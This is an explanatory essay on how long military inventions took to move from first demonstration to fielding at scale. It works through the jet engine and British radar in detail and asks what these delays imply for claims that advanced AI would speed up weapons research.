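# How long military inventions take to reach the field at scale, and what this implies for AI-driven weapons research

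## What counts as a lead time, and how is it measured?

A weapon's lead time is the time between two stated milestones. In war, the two most important are the first working demonstration, such as an engine running on a test bench, and fielding at scale, when there are enough weapons, trained people and support to affect a campaign. For the jet engine, radar, the atomic bomb and guided bombs, the time between these two ranged from a few years to more than half a century.

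Artificial intelligence gives people a new reason to measure these delays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superhuman AI (AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work) would bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect much the same of technology in general. Even if they are right about research, someone would still have to test each new weapon, make it in quantity, teach people to use it and work out how to fight with it before it gave a military advantage. Older weapons give some idea of how long those jobs take once the invention exists.

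### The six milestones

| Milestone | Meaning | Work that leads to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone describes the weapon, or the principle behind it | Research and laboratory experiments |
| Demonstration | The first physical proof that the principle works | Engineering: making the parts small, strong and reliable enough for a complete weapon |
| Prototype | An early complete version, for testing and not for issue to forces | Tests, redesign and plans for manufacture |
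| Production decision | A government commits money to making the weapon in quantity | Factories tool up, the first units come off the line, the first crews train |
| First operational use | A military unit uses the weapon on a real mission, however small the numbers | Output rises, more units train, and the force changes its tactics and organisation |
| Fielding at scale | Enough weapons, trained people and support exist to affect a campaign | |

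Real weapons pass these points less neatly than a table suggests. An idea can come before the hardware it needs. A US Air Force study group raised the possibility of steering bombs with laser beams in 1958, two years before anyone had a working laser, according to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007), a history from a Washington defence think tank.

A first demonstration is harder to use as a starting point, because people disagree about what it proved. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer showed shipping companies a device that sent out radio waves and picked up their reflections from passing objects. The companies were impressed but bought nothing, because their ships could already communicate with one another by wireless. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) treats the device as the forerunner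 of radar. Britain's air-defence network of 1939 took 35 years if the count starts with that device, but about four if it starts in the mid-1930s, when researchers produced pulsed beams that could give warning of aircraft. The later start is better for air defence, because nothing in 1904 had shown that radio could detect an object as small as an aeroplane.

The step from demonstration to prototype is also easy to underestimate. A principle that works once in a laboratory needs much more development before engineers can rely on it inside a complete weapon. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined 40 programmes that entered a Pentagon fast track between 2018 and 2025. The track is supposed to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes started with immature technologies.

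The choice of end date changes the measured lead time as much as the choice of start date. In September 1943 German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided bombs. Laser-guided bombs were first used in combat 25 years later, in 1968, but guided weapons became the norm only over the American air campaigns of 1999 to 2003, nearly 60 years after the sinking. The shorter interval measures how long it took to get an accurate and practical bomb, and the longer one how long it took an air force to build its operations around one. Any such date is partly a matter of judgment. Watts, who starts the story of guided weapons and their targeting networks in the 1940s, calls his own start dates "somewhat arbitrary, but defensible".

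Official statistics cover a narrower span, which leaves out most of the research beforehand and most of the build-up afterwards. A major American programme formally begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon approves full engineering development. The phase after that can include training, a first slow run of production, operational tests and the decision to produce at full rate, according to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. The measured period ends at initial operational capability, which GAO describes as the weapon in its minimum usefully deployable form. Typically, this means some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. That milestone doesn't require use in combat, and it can come long before there are enough of the weapons to matter in a war.

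Even when analysts measure this same span, they get different answers for the same class of programme. GAO found an average of 11 years for 43 current programmes that had reached initial capability, and an expected average of about 12.4 years for 17 that had not. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, found a median of about eight years, with no upward trend since the late 1980s. Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, found an average of 7.6 years across 128 programmes.

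Some of the gap comes from where the count starts. For programmes that began on the fast track, GAO counts from the start of that earlier effort. Antón counts from Milestone B, or from Milestone C, the entry to production, for programmes that skipped B. The 17 programmes in his set that started at C took only 3.5 years on average, as one would expect when the count starts after most of the development.

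Measured lead times also depend on which programmes are counted. Antón includes only finished programmes, and those begun since 2010 took 5.1 years, compared with 8.1 for older ones. He interprets this as a real gain in speed, though he is cautious because the numbers are small and the mix of weapons has changed. But his data end in April 2025, so a programme begun in 2019 is included only if it finished within about six years. Slower programmes of the same age are still missing, which probably explains part of the improvement.

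Tate points out that cancelled programmes distort the averages in a similar way, because many of them would have taken longer than average had they continued. His example is the US Marine Corps, which began trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier in 1995 and, three programme names later, did not expect to field one before 2025. The measured lead time restarted with each new name, so it left out the years the marines had already waited.

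### When is a weapon fielded at scale?

Each of the four inventions needs its own test for reaching the field at scale, because no single number of units works for every technology. Owning a hundred atomic bombs is very different from owning a hundred radar sets.

For radar, the test is national coverage, meaning a chain of stations that watches the approaches an attacker would use and an organisation that can act on the warnings. Britain had this by September 1939. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, Germany and the United States then had prototype sets superior to almost all the British ones, but no effective organisation to use them. Comparing the equipment alone would therefore have put the wrong countries ahead. The date is open to argument, because the British system had not yet faced a serious attack in 1939, and Watts dates its first success to the Battle of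 Britain in 1940. The test also leaves out compact microwave sets, which arrived only in 1940–41.

Jets count as fielded at scale once squadrons fly them regularly in combat. This test is lenient, because a few squadrons can fight every week without changing the course of a campaign. Requiring jets to make up most of a fighter force would move the date to after the Second World War.

Atomic bombs count as fielded when a country has a stockpile and the means to deliver it. The general definition fits them badly, because the two bombs dropped in August 1945 affected a war when the United States had almost no others. For a country facing an enemy that can strike back, numbers and aircraft matter more, and whether it has a usable atomic force also depends on the target. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Watts notes that even in 1953 its stockpile was tiny beside the American one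 and its bombers had no operational capability to strike the continental United States with atomic weapons, although they might have managed to use a crude bomb in Korea by 1951 or 1952.

For guided bombs, the threshold is a majority of the weapons that aircraft drop. This share is easy to check, but it does not measure the bombs' effect. Laser-guided bombs were only a small fraction of what American aircraft dropped during North Vietnam's 1972 offensive, yet Watts accepts the judgement that their accuracy made them the key munitions. The majority also describes only American use. Guided munitions are bombs, missiles or torpedoes that correct their course towards a target after release. They are of little use without a battle network, which consists of the sensors, communications and command posts that find targets and direct weapons to them. When Watts wrote in 2007, only the United States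 had been able to pay for both the munitions and the network on a global scale.

### Testing, production, training and doctrine

Four kinds of work fill the later part of a lead time. One is testing whether the weapon does what its designers intended, first under engineers' control and then with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Testing takes a long time partly because each fault it reveals has to be repaired and the repair tested.

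Production begins slowly. The production ramp, the rise in output from the first units to the planned rate, depends on tools, materials and skilled workers at both the suppliers and the final factory.

Crews, mechanics and commanders need training to use the weapon and keep it working. A force cannot train many people until it has instructors, and at the start it has none.

Doctrine is a force's agreed methods for using its weapons and organising its units. It is easy to overlook because it leaves no hardware behind, but it can delay the adoption of a weapon that already works. Watts blames the US Air Force's long hesitation over laser-guided bombs after Vietnam mainly on the beliefs of its fighter pilots, not on immature technology.

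### The critical path and concurrency

These jobs overlap, so the lead time is the length of the critical path, the chain of steps that takes longest from start to finish, rather than the sum of all the jobs' lengths. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a guide to project schedules, explains that this chain sets the earliest possible completion date. A step off the chain has "float", the amount of time it can slip without delaying completion.

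Suppose engineers need 24 months to design a missile. They then spend 18 months testing it and correcting its faults, after which a factory needs 24 months to build the 500 missiles the navy wants. Crews need 30 months of training, which can start on simulators as soon as the design is settled. The missiles are ready after 24 + 18 + 24 = 66 months and the crews after 24 + 30 = 54. Design, testing and production form the critical path, and training has 12 months of float, meaning it could finish up to 12 months late without delaying deployment.

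If AI did the design in one month, everything after it would happen 23 months sooner, and the navy would have its force after 43 months instead of 66. Design would be 24 times as fast, but the whole lead time would fall by about a third. If AI cut the training to one month instead, the navy would gain nothing, because the crews would just wait longer for their missiles.

The critical path can also move. Suppose the design still takes 24 months, but a better factory builds the missiles in 6 months instead of 24. The missiles are now ready after 48 months, but the crews still need 54. The navy therefore gets the weapon only 12 months sooner, even though production is 18 months shorter, because crew training now finishes last. Estimating how much time faster research would save on a real weapon requires knowing its current critical path and how that path would change as research sped up.

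Another way to save time is concurrency, which means starting production or training before development is finished. If the factory in the example begins work 6 months into the tests instead of waiting for all 18, the last missile arrives after 54 months, a year sooner. But if a late test reveals a serious fault, the navy must repair the missiles it already has and change the production line. If that takes 15 months, the force is ready after 69 months, 3 months later than if the factory had waited.

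Programmes that overlapped development with production have had mixed results. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, lists the Polaris submarine and the Minuteman missile among the cases that others had cited as successes. By contrast, the US Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before the programme ended in 1985 amid doubts about whether the gun worked well enough. More recently, GAO called the overlap "a significant contributor to many of the problems" of the F-35 fighter, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says*.

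Glass also looked for a general pattern in 14 weapons that the Pentagon developed in the 1970s, measuring concurrency as the share of initial operational testing that each plan left until after production had begun. Concurrency explained only a couple of percentage points of the variation in schedule delays and about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. The sample is small. A bigger problem is that the study measured delay against each programme's own plan, so a concurrent programme with an ambitious plan can finish late and still deliver sooner than a cautious one. Glass suggested that the Pentagon draw up a second schedule, with as little overlap as possible, for its most important concurrent programmes, so that Congress could see how much time the overlap was supposed to save.

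Until the 1960s the United States seldom took this gamble in peacetime. It did so in wartime, when a weapon that arrived late might have been useless. Examples are the depth charges of the First World War and the atomic bomb in the Second.

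## How long did the jet engine take?

The jet engine took a little over seven years to go from its first bench test to regular use by fighter squadrons. Britain and Germany each ran one in 1937, and both sent jets into action in July 1944. The United States started later and had a working British engine to copy, but no American jet saw combat before the Korean War.

A turbojet draws in air at the front, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas expands through a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor through a shared shaft. The remaining energy sends the gas out of the nozzle as a fast jet, which pushes the aircraft forward. The turbojet was attractive for high-speed flight because research by 1930 had suggested that propellers would lose efficiency sharply at very high speeds, where a turbojet gains it, according to *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*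 (Budrass, 2018), an article by a historian of the German aircraft industry.

The turbine is the hard part of a jet engine to build. Its blades sit in hot gas all the time, whereas a piston engine's cylinders reach their peak temperature only briefly in each cycle. The rotation also pulls the blades outwards with great force. Germany's main wartime jet engine, the Junkers Jumo 004, turned 8,700 times a minute. Ordinary steel slowly stretches under such heat and tension, a process called creep. Alloys rich in nickel, chromium or cobalt hold their shape much longer.

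Early gas turbines also burned far too much fuel, and American aviation experts lost interest in them. The best design by Sanford Moss of General Electric, the leading American researcher before the First World War, used four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine, according to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*.

### From the patent to the squadrons

| Milestone | Germany | Britain | United States |
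|---|---|---|---|
| First engine run | March or September 1937 | April 1937 | March 1942, with a version of the British engine |
| First jet flight | August 1939 | May 1941 | October 1942 |
| Decision to produce | May or August 1943 | February 1940 | By August 1943 |
| First operational use | July 1944 | July 1944 | After the Second World War |
| Regular use in combat | October 1944 | Summer 1944 | 1950 |

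Frank Whittle recalled in a lecture that he began thinking about new aircraft engines in 1928, as a Royal Air Force cadet (Whittle, 1945). He applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry did not classify the patent, so anyone could read it from April 1931, and German research institutes and aircraft firms soon had copies. These details come from the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, which Whittle's son Ian compiled.

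Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, began work a few years after Whittle and took his idea to the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Mortimer, in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, suspects that von Ohain's professors had discussed Whittle's patent, but offers no direct evidence. He also reports that von Ohain dated their engine's first run to March 1937, a month before Whittle's, while Heinkel dated it to September. The German engine burned hydrogen at first, whereas Whittle's used diesel oil from the start. Which engine ran first matters to the question of who invented the jet, but six months is a small part of a seven-year lead time.

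Heinkel's He 178 made the first jet flight in late August 1939, and Britain's Gloster E.28/39 followed on 15 May 1941. The Messerschmitt Me 262, the fighter Germany eventually used in large numbers, first flew on jet power alone on 18 July 1942.

Britain decided to produce jet engines more than a year before it had flown one, while Germany waited until at least ten months after the Me 262's successful flight. Both countries still fielded jets at about the same time. A nine-aircraft German unit became operational on 20 July 1944, according to Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, and the RAF received its first Gloster Meteors that month and used them against V-1 flying bombs. (The Cambridge chronology puts the Me 262's debut in October, when the first full fighter unit began to attack Allied bombers.) Britain's early order evidently saved little time because the engine didn't yet work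 well enough.

Jets did not become the standard fighter until about the Korean War of 1950–53, when both sides relied on them for air combat. The lead time to that point was about 13 years.

### The Jumo 004, step by step

For most of its development, the Me 262 had an airframe but no usable jet engine. It first flew in April 1941, with a piston engine in the nose. BMW had promised a jet engine with 1,300 pounds of thrust by the end of 1939, but the one it tested in late 1940 produced only 570, according to HistoryNet. When a pilot took off with two BMW jets on 25 March 1942, both jets failed, and he landed using the piston engine. Mechanics found that compressor blades had broken off.

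Junkers was more cautious. Its team, under Anselm Franz, set out to design the simplest turbojet it could, accepting some loss of performance. The engine first ran in October 1940. Vibration in the compressor's fixed blades then delayed the work until engineers replaced the aluminium blades with steel ones. The engine passed a ten-hour endurance run in December 1941, and two of these engines powered the Me 262's first successful jet flight in July 1942.

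This version, the 004A, used nickel, cobalt and molybdenum freely. Germany was short of all three, so it could not mass-produce the engine. Franz's team had begun work on a replacement, the 004B, soon after the first bench run. They made the flame tubes, in which the fuel burns, from mild steel with a baked-on coating of aluminium to stop oxidation. They also developed hollow turbine blades cooled by air inside them. The first blades were made of an alloy with 30 per cent nickel, and later ones of an alloy with almost none. The equivalent British alloy was about half nickel.

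The redesign made the engine 100 kg lighter and saved about 60 kg of nickel on each one. It also let factories make blades from folded sheet metal, which may have been as valuable as the nickel savings. But the redesigned engine had a short life because none of the German alloys resisted heat as well as the British one.

In late 1943 turbine blades began to break. The Junkers engineers looked for flaws in the metal and roughness on its surface, but found no explanation. In December Max Bentele, a vibration specialist from Heinkel's rival jet project, worked out that the engine's normal running speeds included one of the blades' natural frequencies, so each turn added to the vibration. He had the blades tapered more and shortened by a millimetre, and had the top speed cut from 9,000 to 8,700 turns a minute. These changes were small, but nobody could have made them until the blades had failed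 in running engines and someone had understood why.

Making the engine durable took longer. According to Price, pre-production engines rarely ran for more than ten hours before mechanics had to replace them, and in spring 1944 they still lasted less than twenty. Junkers kept altering the engine, so its factories had no fixed design to mass-produce. In June 1944 the nominal life reached 25 hours. The Luftwaffe accepted this, and the factories built production engines in reasonable numbers in August and September.

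Other accounts give figures from 10 to 50 hours. Some describe different versions of the engine, and some count the hours until an overhaul while others count the hours until replacement. HistoryNet reports that at the end of the war the engine needed an overhaul after 10 hours and replacement after 25.

Few German fighters lasted long enough for the 004B's 25-hour life to be the main worry. Budrass describes a 1942 investigation which found that, on average, a Focke-Wulf 190 on the Western front survived 25 hours of service and a Messerschmitt 109 in the east survived 65. The air force had until then demanded 100 hours between engine overhauls, and the 004B became acceptable once that standard was dropped.

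### How many engines and aircraft did Germany build?

German firms built almost 6,500 turbojets by the end of the war, against 745 in Britain and 296 in the United States. More than 5,000 of the German engines were Jumo 004s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) says the 004B was in full production by March 1944, but the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* says large-scale production began only late that year. The museum's date fits the company's own figures better. Junkers made 234 engines in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third, so about three quarters of the total were built in the last seven or eight months of the war.

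Forced labourers produced part of this output. The Mittelwerk, a tunnel complex in the Harz mountains that also made V-2 rockets, began producing the 004B in September 1944 and made about 2,400 of the engines. At least 20,000 prisoners died as a result of the Mittelwerk project, according to the Deutsches Museum's *Turbojet engine*.

Germany's ninefold lead over Britain in engine numbers also seems to disappear when measured in flying hours. According to Russell's review of Hermione Giffard's history *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, the first British production engine, the Welland, ran for 150 hours between overhauls, and about a third of the German engines never entered service. If all 745 British engines had matched the Welland, they would have given about 112,000 hours before their first overhaul. Some 4,300 usable German engines at 25 hours each would have given about 108,000. This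 comparison is rough because it treats each country's engines as a single type.

Estimates of how many Me 262s were built run from just over 1,200 to about 1,430. The lower figure counts aircraft the Luftwaffe had accepted by the end of April 1945, and the higher figure probably includes others that left the factory but never reached the Luftwaffe. Few of them fought. Front-line units had about 180 on 9 April 1945, the most Price found on any date. On their best day, 31 March, Me 262s flew 58 sorties and shot down 16 aircraft, less than one per cent of the Allied force over Germany.

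### Did Hitler delay the Me 262?

People often blame Hitler for the Me 262's delay. On 23 May 1944 he learned that Messerschmitt was building it purely as a fighter, lost his temper and insisted that the first ones carry bombs. In the usual account, given by Air & Space Forces Magazine, factories then had to alter the aircraft and full production slipped to the autumn.

The timing doesn't support this. The Luftwaffe accepted the first 16 pre-production aircraft in April 1944, after they had stood waiting for engines. The 004B's design was not settled until June. By September, more than a hundred finished fighter airframes still had no engines. Hitler withdrew the order that month, and the first full fighter unit was ready by the end of September. Price calculates that the order delayed that unit by less than three weeks.

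The order did affect who got the aircraft. In January 1945, 52 of the roughly 60 Me 262s in operational units were fighter-bombers, and they achieved little. There was other political interference too. Budrass says that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, withheld resources from the Me 262 and its engine to discredit Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production. It is unclear how much this delayed the aircraft.

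A better argument for a missed opportunity is that more engineers working on the turbine in 1941 and 1942 might have found its faults sooner. Germany was short of qualified people for its several competing jet projects. In 1942 senior Luftwaffe officers saw the jet as an interesting novelty and ordered 15 pre-production aircraft, and later 30. Ordering more airframes would have achieved nothing without engines, and Price thinks production began too early, if anything.

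### Pilots, fuel and airfields

By January 1945 Messerschmitt had delivered more than 500 Me 262s and was adding about 36 a week, but none were operational as day fighters. Three fighter groups were still training, and bad weather and American raids kept interrupting their training.

The Luftwaffe was so short of trained pilots that it turned to its disbanded bomber units, whose pilots could fly on instruments but had little training in air combat. On 9 February one unit of these pilots lost six jets to American Mustangs and damaged only one bomber. Walther Hagenah, an experienced fighter pilot who converted to the Me 262 that winter, told Price that his ground school lasted one afternoon and that some of his comrades had flown only about a hundred hours. He thought these comrades could take off and land but were of little use in combat.

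The engine was hard for inexperienced pilots to handle. Moving the throttle too fast could put out the flame or start a fire. A pilot who had slowed down to land could not easily speed up and try again, so Allied fighter pilots learned to wait near the airfields. In its first full month of operations, the first Me 262 fighter unit lost six aircraft in combat and seven to accidents and technical failures.

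Fuel shortages had grounded many of the Luftwaffe's piston-engined fighters by April 1945, but they affected the jets less because jets burned a different fuel. Hagenah believed that the factories were making enough jet fuel and spare engines, but the transport system had broken down so badly that supplies often failed to arrive. Even with plenty of aircraft and pilots, the Luftwaffe would have struggled to fly its jets regularly.

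### A desperate substitute or a serious programme?

Historians disagree about why Germany built so many jets. Giffard argues that they were a substitute that was easier to build, adopted because Germany had failed to develop faster piston-engined aircraft and was running short of materials and skilled labour. A Jumo 004 took about 700 hours of work, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine, although BMW had cut the time for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war. Giffard restated the argument in Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024), which calls the jets inferior replacements for piston engines, adopted because they suited the war economy.

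Budrass replies that the programme was serious from the beginning. In February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German Air Ministry planned to spend about 25 million marks on jet and rocket engines in 1940 and 1941. That was about £2.3 million, more than the £1.3 million that Whittle's company received from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943, though the German sum covered rockets too. Willy Messerschmitt had told the ministry in 1938 that he had no use for a bigger piston engine, because it would waste fuel and metal at high speeds. Switching Junkers to jets also meant retooling its factories and losing output for a time, which would have made little sense if the ministry had only wanted more engines quickly.

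Giffard dates the German production decision to August 1943, three and a half years after Britain's, which makes it look late and hurried. Budrass dates it to 25 May 1943 and cites the minutes of the meeting, so his date is probably the better one for the engine. Price dates the large-scale order for the aircraft to August, so the two dates may mark different steps. The difference hardly affects the lead time, because the engine was not ready for mass production until June 1944.

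At that May meeting the ministry's head of engine development called the 004B "technically more mature than any aero-engine". The blades began to fail within months, so the remark is better evidence of the officials' confidence than of the engine's quality, though Budrass takes it as evidence of quality.

In *What is technical success?*, Giffard (2018) denies belittling German engineers. She says she used "Ersatz" to mean that the engine was worse than existing piston engines on some crucial measures, and that officials knowingly gave up reliability and safety to get jets into the air quickly and in quantity. Budrass accepts that Germany lowered its standards for all aircraft, but considers this sensible because the aircraft survived so briefly.

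Budrass is more convincing on when the effort began and how much money it had, but Giffard better explains why an engine with a 25-hour life went into mass production. On either account, accepting a 25-hour life shortened the German lead time. If the Luftwaffe had insisted on its old requirement of 100 hours, it would probably have ended the war without a jet in service.

### What held each country back?

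Germany took between seven and seven and a half years to get from von Ohain's first engine run to regular combat in October 1944. The engine was the limiting factor, mainly because it was hard to make a turbine last with the metals Germany could spare. The Jumo 004 engine took about three years and eight months to get from its first run to a design fit for mass production. Once engines arrived, training and supply became the limiting factors.

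Britain took about seven years and three months from Whittle's first run to field the jet engine. At first the work was short of money. The Air Ministry saw no military value in the engine, refused a research grant in 1936 and began serious funding only in June 1939. The next problem was turning a laboratory engine into one that a factory could make. The government gave the production contract to the car maker Rover, which altered the design. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Rolls-Royce Derwent Mk.1* describes how Whittle considered the changes unsound and relations soured. In July 1942 two Rover engines could not get a Meteor off the ground. Rolls-Royce took over in 1943 and began deliveries in May 1944. Britain also felt less urgency than Germany, because it already had good piston engines and the ministry did not want jets to disrupt their production.

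Mortimer repeats the claim that full official backing for Whittle might have shortened the war. The usual objection is that turbine alloys were not good enough in the 1930s. Whittle had expected better alloys, and they were available by mid-1942, but that was five years after his engine first ran. Earlier funding would have helped most in the six years between his patent and the founding of his company. Measuring the delay from the first demonstration leaves those years out.

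In the United States, the first obstacle was disbelief. In the mid-1930s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pratt & Whitney told the designer Vladimir Pavlecka that a jet engine would not work and would be useless even if it did. The Navy worried that jets would set fire to its carriers' wooden decks. Spencer's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024) notes that historians have also criticised the government's aeronautical research body for overlooking the turbojet. Attitudes changed in 1941, when General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army's air forces, saw Whittle's engine in Britain.

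A British engine and design details reached America in October 1941, and General Electric had its own version running by March 1942. The Bell P-59 flew with it that October, but its top speed was 404 mph, slower than the best piston-engined fighters. Secrecy slowed the next attempt, since the Army did not tell Lockheed about the British jets until May 1943. Lockheed's P-80 passed 500 mph in June 1944 and went into production after the war. It therefore took three to four years to get from General Electric's first run to production, and about eight to get to combat, although the United States was at peace for nearly five of those eight years.

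The United States is the closest example of a country getting the basic research with almost no work of its own. The British engine saved it years of experiments, but it still had no jets in combat when Japan surrendered, almost four years after the engine arrived. It had much less reason to hurry than Germany did because its piston fighters were good enough to win the war, so a more desperate country might have fielded the same engine sooner.

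## How long did radar take?

Britain took about four and a half years to get from its first radar demonstration, in February 1935, to a working air-defence system, in September 1939. Within five months of the demonstration, British scientists had a set that could detect aircraft 40 miles away. Most of the remaining time went on building stations and learning how to turn echoes into orders for fighter pilots. The jet engine took well over two years longer than radar.

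A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves. An aircraft reflects a tiny part of the pulse, and a receiver measures how long the echo takes to return. Radio waves travel about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that returns in that time comes from an aircraft about 150 km away. By comparing the echo at different aerials, operators can also estimate the aircraft's direction and height. A transmitter that runs continuously can reveal a nearby aircraft, because the reflection disturbs the signal, but finding the aircraft's position that way is hard. DeGering's *Radar Contact*, a history of radar and fighter control, compares such equipment to a trip wire.

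### Building the Chain Home stations

The device that Hülsmeyer failed to sell in 1904 could detect ships 3 km away, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. Others returned to the idea over the next 30 years without producing a weapon. In June 1930 researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory discovered by accident that passing aircraft reflected their radio signals, but they had little money to follow this up.

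Britain had a more pressing reason to try. In the Royal Air Force's summer exercises of 1934, half the bombers that attacked by day got through without meeting a fighter. The Air Ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard and asked the radio researcher Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt replied that they could not, but that they might detect aircraft. According to UKSSDC's *1935*, his proposal combined two techniques that radio researchers already used: timing echoes from the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and finding the direction of thunderstorms.

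On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver about six miles from a radio station at Daventry while a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the station's beam. The beam was continuous because the team had no pulse transmitter yet. One run was disappointing, but on the other three the receiver picked up the aircraft up to eight miles away. The source is Basil Collier's official history of British air defence (1957, online at ibiblio).

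Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of RAF research, quickly provided £12,300, and by July the team's new pulsed set was detecting aircraft at 35 to 40 miles. In December the Treasury approved £60,000 for five stations around the Thames Estuary, the first in the Chain Home network.

The Air Ministry expected to have the five stations within six months, but the tall masts were slow to erect. Only one station, with a single transmitter tower, took part in the RAF's first radar exercise in September 1936. It did so badly that "a good sound locator would have done better", according to a recollection in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. The engineers found that the transmitter was too weak and fixed the problem within days. Watson-Watt persuaded the head of the RAF that the principle was already proved.

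By the summer of 1937 only one station was working satisfactorily. The Air Ministry calculated that if it finished the first five before starting the other fifteen, the chain would not be ready before the spring of 1940. It therefore ordered the whole chain at once, an example of concurrency. The gamble succeeded. Without it, the RAF would have had the full chain for at most a few months before the German air offensive in the summer of 1940.

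The ministry also saved time by accepting modest equipment from established electrical firms. Watson-Watt's rule, which Warfare History Network calls his "cult of the imperfect", was to give the forces the third-best design, because the best was impossible and the second-best always came too late. This is partly why the British sets were less advanced than the German ones.

Five stations were operational in August 1938. After the Munich crisis that September, officials set 1 April 1939 as the deadline for the rest, and the chain began a continuous watch at Easter. Most sources count 18 to 21 Chain Home stations at the outbreak of war. DeGering gives 29 for April 1939, but this is probably a later total, since the Office of the Secretary of Defense study counts 18 in September 1939 and 30 by the summer of 1940. By the outbreak of war, the government had placed radar contracts worth £10 million,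 more than 150 times the sum it had approved for the first five stations.

### From an echo to an interception

Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, his official despatch as head of Fighter Command, describes how the system worked in 1940:

1. Operators at a coastal station saw an echo and estimated the aircraft's position. The stations stood about 30 miles apart and had an average range of about 80 miles.
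2. They telephoned each position to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north of London. Staff there compared the overlapping reports, discarded surplus ones and tried to work out whether the aircraft were friendly. Dowding considered this the hardest and most important part of their job.
3. The filter room sent the resulting track down direct telephone lines to several operations rooms at once. Plotters in each room marked it with counters on a large map. The counters changed colour every five minutes, so that staff could remove old ones before they misled anyone.
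4. The commander of a group, which covered a large region, decided which of its sectors should meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector commander chose the squadrons.
5. A sector controller gave the pilots a course and height by radio, in simple code words such as "vector" and "angels". Selected fighters transmitted a signal for 15 seconds in every minute, so that ground stations could find their positions too.

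A report could get from a radar station to a sector in as little as four minutes. A bomber flying at 250 mph covers about 17 miles in that time, and takes about 19 minutes to cover the average radar range of 80 miles. If a fighter squadron then needed five minutes to take off, it had about ten minutes to climb and find the enemy before the bombers reached the coast. A few minutes' delay in a telephone exchange or filter room could therefore cancel out the benefit of a better radar set.

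The radar stations also left large gaps. They could not follow aircraft inland, where the Observer Corps, a volunteer force, tracked them by sight and sound. They missed anything flying below 1,000 feet. The first Chain Home Low station, a smaller type built to fill that gap, opened in December 1939, three months after the war began. Estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent.

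The organisation eventually had four groups and 27 sectors, which together with Dowding's headquarters made 32 operations rooms, each with its own map table and staff. Separate telephone operators sent air-raid warnings to about 130 districts. Many of the radar operators and plotters were women, whom the RAF began to train after three typists at its research station proved good at reading the screens. Dowding wrote that radar grew so fast, and overseas commands asked for so much of it, that training technical staff became very difficult. The shortage of technical staff lasted well into the war. In June 1941 Lord Beaverbrook, a government minister, appealed to the whole Commonwealth for trained men to "man the chain", according to NZ Electronics' *Engineering Radar in the Second World War*.

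### Practising before the radar was ready

The RAF started working out how to use radar long before it had enough stations to practise with. In August 1936 Tizard began a series of interception trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London. Campbell notes in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* that the trials had still not used any radar by April 1937. Instead, bombers at first flew an agreed straight course from a known starting point, and fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs.

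Interceptions became much harder once the bombers could turn, because controllers had to keep calculating new courses. Tizard suggested that the controller imagine a line between the fighters and the bombers, measure the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and send the fighters off at the same angle from their end of the line. If both flew at the same speed, they would meet where their courses crossed. During one trial the station commander saw that a calculation was wrong and guessed a new course by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work by instinct, and brought in more controllers and aircraft. By April 1937 controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber in 85 per cent of trials, even when it changed height, speed and course.

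The Biggin Hill trials were supposed to last a few months but took two years. If the RAF had waited to begin them until the first five radar stations were working in August 1938, the trials might have run until August 1940, when the Luftwaffe was already attacking. The RAF might have learned faster with working radar, but it probably could not have learned everything in one year.

Other problems appeared only once several stations were running. In an exercise in August 1937, three stations often sent duplicate reports, so the RAF set up its first experimental filter room. In the summer of 1939, during the first complete test of the system, observers noticed that plotters often lost raids that crossed from one section to another. They recommended giving one officer the sole job of following raids across the boundaries, which cost almost nothing but which nobody had seen the need for until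 the whole system was running.

Britain also had a head start that is not counted in the four and a half years. The historian David Jordan argues that the RAF had developed its air defences throughout the interwar years. The Observer Corps dated from 1925, and planners already had schemes for fighters, guns and communications. A country that had to build all this first would probably have taken longer.

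Radar for night fighting took longer too. Tizard foresaw in 1936 that good daytime warning would push an enemy into attacking at night, but the RAF gave priority to Chain Home because it had too few researchers and factories to do everything. In mid-November 1940 Britain had 100 aircraft in the air during a raid on Birmingham, and the only German loss was an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for each aircraft it shot down. After it introduced better airborne sets and a new type of ground radar that could guide individual fighters, the figure fell to 47.

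### Germany, the United States and Japan

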